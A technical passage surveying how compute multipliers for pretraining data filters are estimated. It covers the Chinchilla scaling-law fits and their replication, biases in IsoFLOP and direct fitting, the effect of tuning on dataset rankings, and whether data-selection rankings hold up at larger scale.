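A small programming decision caused the early stop that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the original fit. The table gives the original constants before rounding and two fits to the reconstructed data, with standard errors in brackets. The first fit leaves out five outliers, models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, with losses up to 70 percent above those of other models with similar compute. The second fit includes them.

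| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Replication, 240 runs | 1.817 (0.03) | 482 (125) | 0.348 (0.02) | 2,085 (1,293) | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Replication, 245 runs | 1.89 (0.04) | 463 (145) | 0.345 (0.02) | 12,530 (61,650) | 0.452 (0.05) |

Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber terms over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging does not move the minimum, but with over 400 runs it makes the objective more than 400 times smaller. The optimiser stops when improvements in the objective become small enough, so it stopped too early.

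The same fault made the results look extremely precise. In each bootstrap refit the optimiser barely moved from its starting point, so all the refits gave nearly the same answer. The published interval for the exponent relating the best model size to compute ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, so their interval is about 50 times as wide. They estimate that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

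Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the penalty for limited data by a further 13 percent or so at 100 billion tokens.

The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit and two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* concludes that the Chinchilla guidance holds up under various perturbations. The guidance is still imprecise for very large models, because the replication is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOPs and above.

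### Why different constants can fit equally well

Adding five outliers to 240 runs multiplied B by six but hardly changed the predictions within the range of the data. The next table applies the three sets of constants to three runs with 20 tokens per parameter. The first two runs are within the range of model sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and the third is far beyond it.

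| Fit | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.531 | 2.154 | 1.795 |
| Replication, 240 runs | 2.530 | 2.173 | 1.878 |
| Replication, 245 runs | 2.530 | 2.191 | 1.936 |

The three predictions agree to within 0.001 for the smallest model but differ by up to 0.14 for the largest. The 240-run fit predicts that a model could reach a loss of 1.936 with about a fortieth of the compute predicted by the 245-run fit.

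The constants can differ so much because different combinations of them can describe the same curve. A is the penalty for a model with one parameter, which is far smaller than any real model. If α rises by 0.01, raising A by 23 percent keeps the penalty at a billion parameters unchanged. B and β are linked in the same way.

E, the irreducible loss, is linked to all of them. Over a limited range of model sizes, losses that approach a high limit quickly look much like losses that approach a low limit slowly. In the example with 1 billion parameters, the 240-run fit has an irreducible loss 0.12 higher than the original fit and a data penalty 0.12 lower. These differences cancel, but the data penalty shrinks with scale and the irreducible loss does not, so the two fits' predictions diverge for larger models.

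Better optimisation only partly helps. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's, and fitted the five constants from 3,125 starting points. The resulting fits were 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible fit. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as these fits and compared predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

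Poor fits account for only some of that spread. In an artificial example with a simpler three-constant law, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the best fit that any point in each box could achieve, and discards the boxes where that fit is too poor. With five constants, it can guarantee a nearly optimal fit, but mapping the range of predictions this way still takes too much computation.

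Actual extrapolation errors can also be large. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, the Chinchilla formula had an average error of about 0.8 percent on the runs it was fitted to and about 9 percent on runs with up to 1,024 times the compute. (These percentages follow from the average Huber losses in the paper.) At a loss of 2.5, a 9 percent error is more than 0.2, far larger than the typical difference in loss between two good datasets.

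A higher fitted α or a lower fitted E is therefore weak evidence that one filter scales better than another. Predicted losses within the tested range are much more reliable. Any claim about which dataset is better far beyond that range depends heavily on E, the constant that small runs constrain least.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two positions for the normalisation layers of a Transformer, called pre-norm and post-norm. When they fitted a separate E for each design, the fitted curves showed post-norm overtaking pre-norm at sizes beyond those they had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one E. They could defend a shared E because both designs trained on the same data. A shared E is harder to justify when comparing datasets, because two datasets can lead to different lowest losses on the same test text.

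### Parabolas at fixed compute

Many labs use a simpler method than the five-constant fit, called IsoFLOP ("equal FLOPs"). They pick a compute budget and train models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run uses the same compute. Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little data. The researchers fit a parabola to the curve and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget. After repeating this for several budgets, they draw a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes and extend it to larger budgets.

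Czech and colleagues found that this method gives biased estimates even on noise-free synthetic data. The valley is only approximately a parabola, and it is lopsided whenever α and β differ. For the original Chinchilla exponents, with model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the optimal size, the method underestimated the optimal number of tokens by 5 percent at 10²⁴ FLOPs. With α three times β, the underestimate was 23 percent. A narrower range of model sizes reduces this bias.

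A second bias appears when the range of sizes is not centred on the best size, which nobody knows in advance. If the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, all the estimates shift by a constant factor. If that factor changes as the budget grows, the slope of the fitted line is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. A narrow range makes this bias worse.

When Czech and colleagues applied the method to data points from the Llama 3 paper, it recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the formula. Following that recommendation at Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The two methods agreed almost exactly after they removed off-centre points and budgets where the loss curve was nearly flat around its minimum, so careful experimental design avoids most of the problem.

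The direct fit also has a weakness, because the data barely constrain A and B. Czech and colleagues reduce this problem with variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values in one step. The program searches over only α and β instead of all five parameters.

The methods were compared on thousands of noisy artificial datasets with lopsided valleys and drifting centres. The worst error in the exponent for the best model size was 716 percent for parabola fits, 44 percent for the direct fit of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 34 percent for variable projection. These conditions were chosen to be unfavourable to parabola fits, but even with symmetric valleys and perfect centring, their estimates had about eight times the variance of those from direct fits.

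Direct fits also suit comparisons between datasets better. A parabola's bias depends on α and β, which filtering can change, so that bias may not cancel when researchers subtract one dataset's result from another's. The straight line also predicts only the best model size, but calculating a compute multiplier requires the loss or accuracy that a model of that size would reach.

### Tuning as a hidden assumption

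Both methods treat each measured loss as the lowest that a model of that size can reach with that many tokens. If some models are poorly tuned, the fitted curve partly reflects differences in tuning.

For each model size, Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings and used the best results. They varied the amount of tuning in four steps, checked the resulting scaling laws on models with 67 million and 134 million parameters, and kept 268-million-parameter models for the final test. With too little tuning, their small models showed no scaling law.

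| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | too noisy for a reliable estimate |
| 64 | clearly visible, but poor at extrapolation |
| 256 | accurate |

So many attempts are needed because small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one such combination for the smaller model and 73 percent for the larger. Giving every model size the same number of attempts makes the small models look worse than they are, which can make the fitted curve look too steep.

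Tuning small models takes little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million parameters or 65,536 models with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model with the data held fixed. The best settings may differ from one dataset to another, so their experiments do not show that 256 combinations are enough for comparing datasets.

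### Learning rates that change the ranking

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fair comparison of datasets uses the best result each one allows, because a developer who adopts a dataset will tune the training to it. Researchers usually train on every dataset with the same settings, which seems fair but leaves out this tuning.

Their simplest experiment compares DCLM-Baseline with a version filtered more strictly for repetitive text. They trained 125-million-parameter models on each dataset at two similar learning rates, both close to the best. DCLM-Baseline had better validation loss and benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the stricter version was better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

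In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used a quality filter that scores web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia. They mixed high-scoring pages with low-scoring ones in six proportions from 50:50 to 100:0, and trained models with 1 billion parameters. Mixtures with more high-scoring text had higher best learning rates. At a rate of 0.003, the 70:30 mixture looked best, but when each mixture had its own best rate, the 50:50 mixture beat it by more than 0.05 in loss on The Pile. In the earlier example with filters X, Y and Z, a lead of 0.05 was equivalent to 1.5 times the compute, so a poorly chosen learning rate can create or hide an advantage as large as those such comparisons are meant to measure.

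To see how common the problem is, Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those of a 774-million-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. When they lowered the small models' learning rate below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tried. Batch size and weight decay had much less effect.

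A simplified calculation suggests why a very low rate helps. After one training step with learning rate η, the loss on the validation text changes by approximately

−η (g_val · g_train) + (η²/2) g_trainᵀ H g_train

The vectors g_val and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the validation and training text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how much a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. This property of the data stays fairly stable across model sizes. The second term depends on curvature and grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and reverse a ranking.

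*DataDecide* found that rankings at a single small scale work well, but it used one fixed configuration for all its datasets, and Wang and colleagues warn that its conclusions may depend on that configuration. Their own evidence is also limited, because their largest models had 1 billion parameters, no run repeated any data, and most of their rankings rely on loss on The Pile, which favours datasets that resemble it.

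Very low learning rates also can't replace tuning in a scaling-law study. Models learn too slowly at these rates to reach the losses of normal training, so the runs can be used to rank datasets but not to fit a scaling curve. Estimating a compute multiplier requires properly trained models, and tuning all of them takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay for their large models. The same search for each of the 53 models in the Apple study would take 3,816 runs per dataset. If small models are as sensitive to their settings in data comparisons as they were for Lourie and colleagues, a plan that uses less compute is to tune the settings for each dataset thoroughly at the smallest sizes and check only a few at the largest.

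## What a compute multiplier is and how it is calculated

A compute multiplier is the compute that a baseline dataset needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute that another dataset needs to reach it:

M = C_baseline / C_method

Suppose it takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach 60 percent accuracy with unfiltered text and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs with filtered text. The filter then has a multiplier of 2. On a graph of accuracy against the logarithm of compute, the horizontal distance between the two curves at 60 percent accuracy is the logarithm of the multiplier.

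Both models should be compute-optimal, because otherwise part of the ratio comes from a bad split of compute between parameters and tokens. That part can be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) calculates the gain from switching to the Chinchilla split from an older recipe that gave too much compute to parameters. At 2023 compute budgets, the switch made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient, with the same model design and data.

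The term "compute multiplier" comes from industry. Betker heard Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, use it in interviews and, in *Compute Multipliers* (2023), defined it as a discovery that improves efficiency "across all model scales". By this definition, a 20 percent improvement is like owning 20 percent more GPUs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei gave the example of a $10 million model that solves 40 percent of some set of coding tasks. A multiplier of 2 reduces the cost of that result to $5 million. According to Amodei, frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10.

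The Apple study cites both and uses nearly the same definition, but it counts FLOPs. A cheaper chip doesn't change this kind of multiplier because the number of FLOPs stays the same.

### Related measures

A gain in accuracy is the vertical distance between the curves. In Amodei's example, ten times the money always adds 20 percentage points, so a multiplier of 2 adds 6 points anywhere on the line. Real curves flatten towards the top, where the same multiplier adds fewer points, so converting points into compute requires knowing the slope of the baseline curve. Betker recommends testing a new dataset by training otherwise identical models for the same time, which shows which dataset is better but not how much compute it saves.

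A compute multiplier also differs from a saving in tokens. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, a dataset with a multiplier of 2 reaches the baseline's score with 1.41 times fewer tokens and a model 1.41 times smaller, which together halve the compute. The saving in tokens equals the saving in compute only if the models are the same size.

Effective compute is a run's real compute times its compute multiplier over some reference method, so a run with a multiplier of 2 has twice as much effective compute as real compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to measure how much training methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They replaced N and D in the Chinchilla formula with effective parameters and effective data, which grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real N and D stay the same. Effective compute is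 6 times their product, so their growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24, effective compute would double every 8. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months. Their method counts better data as algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of that progress.

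The compute-equivalent gain is the measure most similar to the compute multiplier. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to compare improvements made after pretraining, such as giving a model a calculator or a web browser. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the improved model and C′ is the estimated compute that an unimproved model would need to perform as well. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks is more than 20.

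This is the same ratio as a compute multiplier, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the two as equivalent. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything. The same warning applies to data filters. In the Apple study, one filter's multiplier over unfiltered data ranged from 1.3 to 17.9 depending on the benchmark.

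### Deriving the multiplier

On the compute-optimal path, the parameter penalty and the data penalty fall with the same power of compute, so the Chinchilla formula needs only one penalty term:

L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

The coefficient K combines A, B, α and β. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the formula becomes L = 1.817 + 2,710/C^0.1783. For a run of 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, it gives a loss of 2.17, the same as the full formula.

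Now suppose that the baseline and the filtered dataset have the same E and the same γ. They reach the same loss when K_baseline/C_baseline^γ equals K_method/C_method^γ. Rearranging gives

M = (K_baseline / K_method)^(1/γ)

The right-hand side does not depend on compute, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. For filter X in the first section's table, the formula gives (0.70/0.65)^(1/0.18) = 1.5.

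A filter might have this effect by making each token more useful. Suppose one filtered token is as useful for training as q unfiltered tokens. A model with N parameters trained on D filtered tokens then reaches the same loss as a model of the same size trained on qD unfiltered tokens, which takes q times the compute. This holds for every N and D, including the best choice of them, so the multiplier is exactly q. In the formula, the filter divides B by q^β and leaves the other constants unchanged. With the corrected constants, a multiplier of 2 corresponds to a B that is 22 percent lower.

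On this account, each selected token is worth q baseline tokens, so a model needs fewer of them and the best ratio of tokens to parameters should fall by a factor of about q. The Apple study found a multiplier of 4.7 for its own filter over unfiltered data, which would imply a ratio nearly five times lower. But the best ratio was around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for both filtered and unfiltered data. This doesn't support the idea that the filter simply makes each token worth more, though the test isn't clean, because the study calculated the ratio from each dataset's own held-out text and the multiplier from benchmarks. A filter that lowered the parameter penalty and the data penalty by the same percentage would leave the ratio unchanged and could have the same multiplier.

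### Curves that are not parallel

If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale. Setting the two losses equal now gives

M = (K_baseline / K_method)^(1/γ_baseline) × C_method^(γ_method/γ_baseline − 1)

With an exponent of 0.19 for the filtered data and 0.18 for the baseline, the multiplier grows as C^0.056, or about 1.5-fold for every 1,000-fold increase in compute. A filter with a multiplier of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs would therefore have a multiplier of about 3 at 10²³.

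A difference in irreducible loss has a larger effect. A fourth filter, W, has the same K and γ as the baseline but an irreducible loss of 1.75 instead of 1.80. The table gives the multipliers of W and the three earlier filters, all four of which have a loss 0.05 below the baseline's at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Filter | Difference from the baseline | M at 10²⁰ FLOPs | M at 10²² FLOPs | M at 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
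| X | lower K | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Y | lower reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs, exponent 0.20 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Z | lower reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs, exponent 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| W | irreducible loss lower by 0.05 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 13.6 |

W's loss is 0.05 lower than the baseline's at every scale, but the baseline needs more and more compute to make up the difference as its curve flattens. At about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, W reaches a loss of 1.80, the baseline's floor. From that scale on, no amount of compute lets the baseline match W, so the multiplier has no finite value. A very large multiplier at an untested scale may therefore reflect little more than an uncertain estimate of E.

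When the multiplier varies with scale, its value also depends on which run's compute defines the scale. The table uses the filtered run's compute, as Davidson and colleagues do. Gundlach and colleagues use the baseline's compute, which would make Y's multiplier at 10²⁴ FLOPs 3.6 instead of 4.2.

Their study is the most detailed recent evidence that efficiency gains can depend on scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, using models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

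Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to a typical large budget in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and estimated that the improvements they considered together gave a compute multiplier of 3,360 over an LSTM. That estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they made the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger and held the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed.

Even a small difference between exponents can matter over such a wide range of compute. A Transformer without several later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues describe the difference from 0.093 as minimal. By the formula above, though, that difference would nearly double the multiplier between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOPs.

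Their results show what can happen to a multiplier, but they ran no experiments on datasets, so the results don't establish whether it happens when the data change. Historical records don't settle this either. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which progress changes the exponents, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their main model, which assumes that progress leaves the exponents unchanged. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the LSTM result, in which researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because they had ever more compute to use. If so, researchers who develop filters on small models could end up with filters that favour small scale.

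A compute multiplier also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year when the baseline is LSTMs, but its multiplier stays at 2 when the baseline is ordinary Transformers. Similarly, a data filter's multiplier could grow with scale relative to unfiltered text while staying constant relative to another filter.

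### Why small errors matter

With γ = 0.18, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 12 percent. A dataset that lowers it by 10 percent therefore has the same effect as using 1.8 times the compute. A 1 percent error in one dataset's reducible loss changes the multiplier by about 6 percent.

This effect is stronger when the exponent is smaller. For MMLU on unfiltered Nemotron-CC, the constants in the Apple study give γ = 0.155, which makes a 10 percent reduction in loss equivalent to 2.0 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, the same reduction is equivalent to 3.1 times the compute. A percentage improvement in loss therefore can't be converted into compute with an exponent borrowed from another study.

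Researchers measure the total loss, and a 1 percent error in it changes the multiplier much more than a 1 percent error in the reducible loss. In the run with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the total loss is 2.17 and the reducible loss is 0.36. One percent of the total is therefore 6 percent of the reducible loss, enough to change the multiplier by about 40 percent. For the baseline in the table at 10²⁴ FLOPs, the reducible loss is only 0.13, and a 1 percent error in the total loss would more than double the multiplier.

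Within the range of the experiments, uncertainty about E and γ does less harm than these figures might suggest. For small gaps, the multiplier is approximately

M ≈ exp(gap in loss / (γ × reducible loss))

The denominator is the slope of the baseline curve, which is how much the loss falls for a small proportional increase in compute. Within the tested range, the runs determine this slope well even if they can't determine E and γ separately.

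Accuracy also varies between runs on the same data. The Apple study trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times on one dataset, with different random starting points and data orderings. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Training that model on ten times as many tokens raised its accuracy by 4.2 points, so 0.24 points corresponds to about 14 percent more tokens. Comparing two datasets with one run on each has a typical error of 0.34 points, which corresponds to about 20 percent more tokens. That error is as large as the multipliers of 1.2 that Amodei calls frequent, which is a good reason to fit a curve to many runs.

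### Averaging over accuracy bins

Each dataset in the Apple study has its own sigmoid for turning loss into accuracy, so the ratio of the K values does not give the multiplier for accuracy. The study calculates it numerically:

1. Predict the accuracy of compute-optimal models for both datasets at many compute budgets.
2. Divide the accuracy scale into bins.
3. For each dataset, average the compute of the predictions that fall in each bin.
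4. In every bin that both curves reach, divide the baseline's compute by the method's.
5. Average these ratios.

Averaging the multiplier over bins makes the result less dependent on any one part of the curve, but the arithmetic mean is the wrong average for ratios because it depends on which dataset is the baseline. Suppose a filter has a multiplier of 4 in one of two bins and 1 in the other, for a mean of 2.5. If the filtered dataset is the baseline instead, the ratios become 0.25 and 1, and their mean is 0.625. Taking the reciprocal gives the filter a multiplier of 1.6 rather than 2.5.

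The error always overstates the advantage being calculated. If one filter needs half the compute of another in the first bin and twice as much in the second, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Reversing the comparison also gives 1.25, so each filter appears to be 25 percent more efficient than the other. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios, avoids this. It gives 1 for the two filters, and for the bins with ratios of 4 and 1 it gives 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other.

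The flaw seems to have had little effect on the Apple study's results. The study's filter has a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered DCLM text, and DCLM-Baseline has one of 2.6. Dividing the two gives 1.8, which matches the multiplier the study reports for its filter over DCLM-Baseline. On the other data pool, the same check gives 2.5 and 2.8 for two baselines, which also match the reported values. If the ratios had varied a lot between bins, the calculated and reported values would probably have disagreed.

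An average, however, cannot show a trend. If a filter's multiplier falls from 4 at low accuracy to 1 at high accuracy, its advantage has disappeared by the end of the experiment, but neither the arithmetic mean of 2.5 nor the geometric mean of 2 shows this. The average also leaves out the highest accuracy bins, because the baseline never reaches them. If both curves run from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs and the multiplier is 4.7, the baseline can match only the filtered models trained with up to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The average therefore excludes the largest filtered models, which are the most relevant to a developer.

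In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) calculate the multiplier at a single reference score instead. They take the baseline's accuracy at a given budget and find the smallest budget at which the other dataset reaches it. The resulting multiplier applies to a specific scale, but it depends on a small part of a noisy curve, so they repeat the whole calculation on simulated data to get error bars. Reporting the multiplier at several scores, with error bars for each, would combine the advantages of both approaches.

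Patel and Han's results also show that multipliers for different improvements may not multiply. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7, for a product of 44. When they changed both together, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, which is only about 15 over six years. They call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark score roughly add up. But additive effects on the score imply multiplicative effects on compute only if the score is linear in the logarithm of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall with changes to the model, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but the combined gain was 7.9. A developer who adds a filter with a multiplier of 2 to a training recipe that is already twice as efficient should therefore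 measure the combined gain rather than assume it is 4.

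## Whether the better method stays better at larger scale

Developers who choose a filter with small models need it to still be better in a training run that may use thousands of times more compute. In DCLM and *DataDecide*, the ranking of datasets mostly stayed the same as models grew. Ardalani and colleagues found fitted curves that cross, and concluded that small experiments are often misleading. However, DCLM and *DataDecide* rank models trained at both small and large scales, while many of the crossings that Ardalani and colleagues report lie far beyond the largest models they trained.

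### Rankings that carry over

For DCLM, Li and colleagues applied ten data selection methods at several scales and compared the scores at each smaller scale with those at 7 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.838 for the smallest models, which had about 400 million parameters, and 0.956 and 0.982 for two intermediate scales. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 400-million-parameter model takes about 1/300 of the compute needed for a 7-billion-parameter one.

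If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.838 means that the method that scores better on small models also scores better at larger scale about 82 percent of the time. This rises to about 90 percent for a correlation of 0.956 and about 94 percent for 0.982. But with only ten methods, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.838 runs from about 0.44 to 0.96. At the lower end, the better method would stay better only 65 percent of the time.

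*DataDecide* is a larger test of the same idea. It covers 25 datasets, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and several versions of Dolma, along with mixtures and more strictly filtered variants. For each dataset, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. They used three random seeds for each dataset and size, for a total of 1,050 models, but stopped most of the repeats early at sizes below 1 billion parameters.

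The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. In each pair, the true winner is the dataset whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher accuracy, averaged over ten benchmarks and three seeds. A prediction method scores a point if it picks the same winner:

decision accuracy = pairs with sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B) / all pairs

Here y is the measured performance of the large models trained on datasets A and B, and ŷ is the predicted performance. Random guessing scores 50 percent. Only the predicted order of the datasets counts, so a method that overestimates every model's performance by ten points can still score 100 percent.

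Ranking the datasets by models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80 percent, or roughly 240 correct pairs out of 300, using 2 percent of the compute of the large models. This is close to the 82 percent implied by DCLM's smallest scale. Some of the roughly 60 wrong pairs are near-ties that noise decided rather than crossovers, since the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds for some datasets.

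Finding the best of 25 datasets is harder than finding the better of two, and a small experiment may well miss the best one, though it will usually find a good one. Under the same normal approximation, a decision accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. At the large scale, the dataset that did best with small models would then be, on average, 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical dataset, compared with 2.0 for the true best.

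*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple study, reports results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens and then on 1.4 trillion. On Nemotron-CC, five datasets ranked in the same order both times. On the DCLM pool, two of four datasets swapped places, but the gaps between them were 0.1 and 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.24 between repeated runs. The leads shrank with longer training. The study's own filter went from 6.3 points ahead of unfiltered DCLM text to 3.2 points ahead.

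### Why likelihood scores help small models

The 80 percent figure comes from judging small models by their accuracy. *DataDecide* also tried judging them by the probability they assign to the correct answer, while still using accuracy to determine the winner at 1 billion parameters. With this score, five benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval) became more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the large model's compute, which is about the compute needed to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens.

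As with bits per byte, the probability a model assigns to a right answer can rise long before its accuracy does. Small models almost never produce a working program on MBPP and HumanEval, so their accuracy is nearly useless for judging the data, but the probabilities they assign to correct programs are still informative.

A benchmark can separate two datasets only if the gap between their scores is large compared with the noise. Suppose the true gap is 1 point and repeated runs on each dataset have a standard deviation of 1 point. One run on each will put them in the right order 76 percent of the time. Halving the noise or doubling the gap raises this to 92 percent. *DataDecide* found that likelihood scores often reduced the noise or widened the gap. MMLU is predictable mainly because it has little noise, and ARC-Easy because datasets differ widely on it.

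The advantage of likelihood over accuracy fades as the small models approach the size of the large ones, where accuracy becomes the better predictor. On two mathematics benchmarks, the likelihoods from small models did not help predict the accuracy of large ones at all. The summed probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, also worked about as well as the probability of the right one, so the likelihoods from small models may mostly reflect familiarity with the subject.

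### What extrapolation added

Fitted curves can in principle predict a crossover, which ranking methods at one scale cannot do. *DataDecide* tested eight ways of fitting these curves, and none led to better decisions than ranking at a single scale with the same compute. The default approach fits loss as a function of compute, L = E + A/C^α, where E, A and α are constants, and then converts loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. The others drop the irreducible loss E, leave out early checkpoints, add an artificial point with perfect accuracy, or predict accuracy directly from compute.

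Part of the reason is that fitting a curve requires training several models, which have to share the compute budget. Another part is prediction error. When fitted to every size except the largest, the default method missed the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models by 3.1 points on average, and the best variant missed by 2.6. Differences in accuracy between good datasets are often smaller than these errors.

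The two-step method with the full Chinchilla formula was off by 65 points. An error like this is expected because every model had 100 tokens per parameter, which makes a poor grid for fitting the formula. The result is therefore fair evidence about low-compute curves fitted to one ratio of tokens to parameters, but much weaker evidence about fits to a full grid, such as the 53 models per dataset in the Apple study.

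*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gets smoother curves from the same models by using the whole course of training instead of only the final checkpoints. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed and the training settings are scaled suitably, the loss curves of small and large models have nearly the same shape after rescaling. The loss partway through training then follows a power law with the same exponent as the final loss, so every checkpoint can be used in the fit. On Dolma 1.7, one of the 25 datasets, the predictions differed from the measured values by 0.3 to 1.3 percent on average, depending on the test text.

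Bu and colleagues repeated these fits for the other 24 datasets to predict training curves. The fits could also help show how many of the apparent crossovers in *DataDecide* are real, at least for loss, because they are far less noisy than benchmark accuracy.

### The case for crossovers

The most extensive evidence against stable rankings comes from QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets that Ardalani and colleagues built from Common Crawl. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, over 100 on each dataset. No model saw any text twice, so repetition cannot explain the results. They applied their filters one after another and kept each intermediate dataset, which shows what each step changed.

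The table gives the constants in the paper's main scaling curves for five of these datasets. It follows the Chinchilla formula, in which A and α apply to the number of parameters. The paper's figures and its description of the fitting use the same convention, but its background section applies A and α to the number of tokens.

| Dataset | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting crawl, filtered by perplexity | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
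| Offensive pages also removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pages with code or placeholder text also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| As above, only pages with high PageRank | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| As above, exact duplicates removed instead | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

(PageRank measures how many important pages link to a page.)

If these constants are right, filtering changes the exponents as well as the coefficients, so a compute multiplier measured at one scale does not hold at another. Ardalani and colleagues also conclude that the best dataset depends on the scale, because the curves cross often. At the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, they conclude that the best number of tokens per parameter differs between datasets by a factor of up to 182, and that removing exact duplicates, which leaves 83 percent of the data, makes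 training 100 times as compute-efficient.

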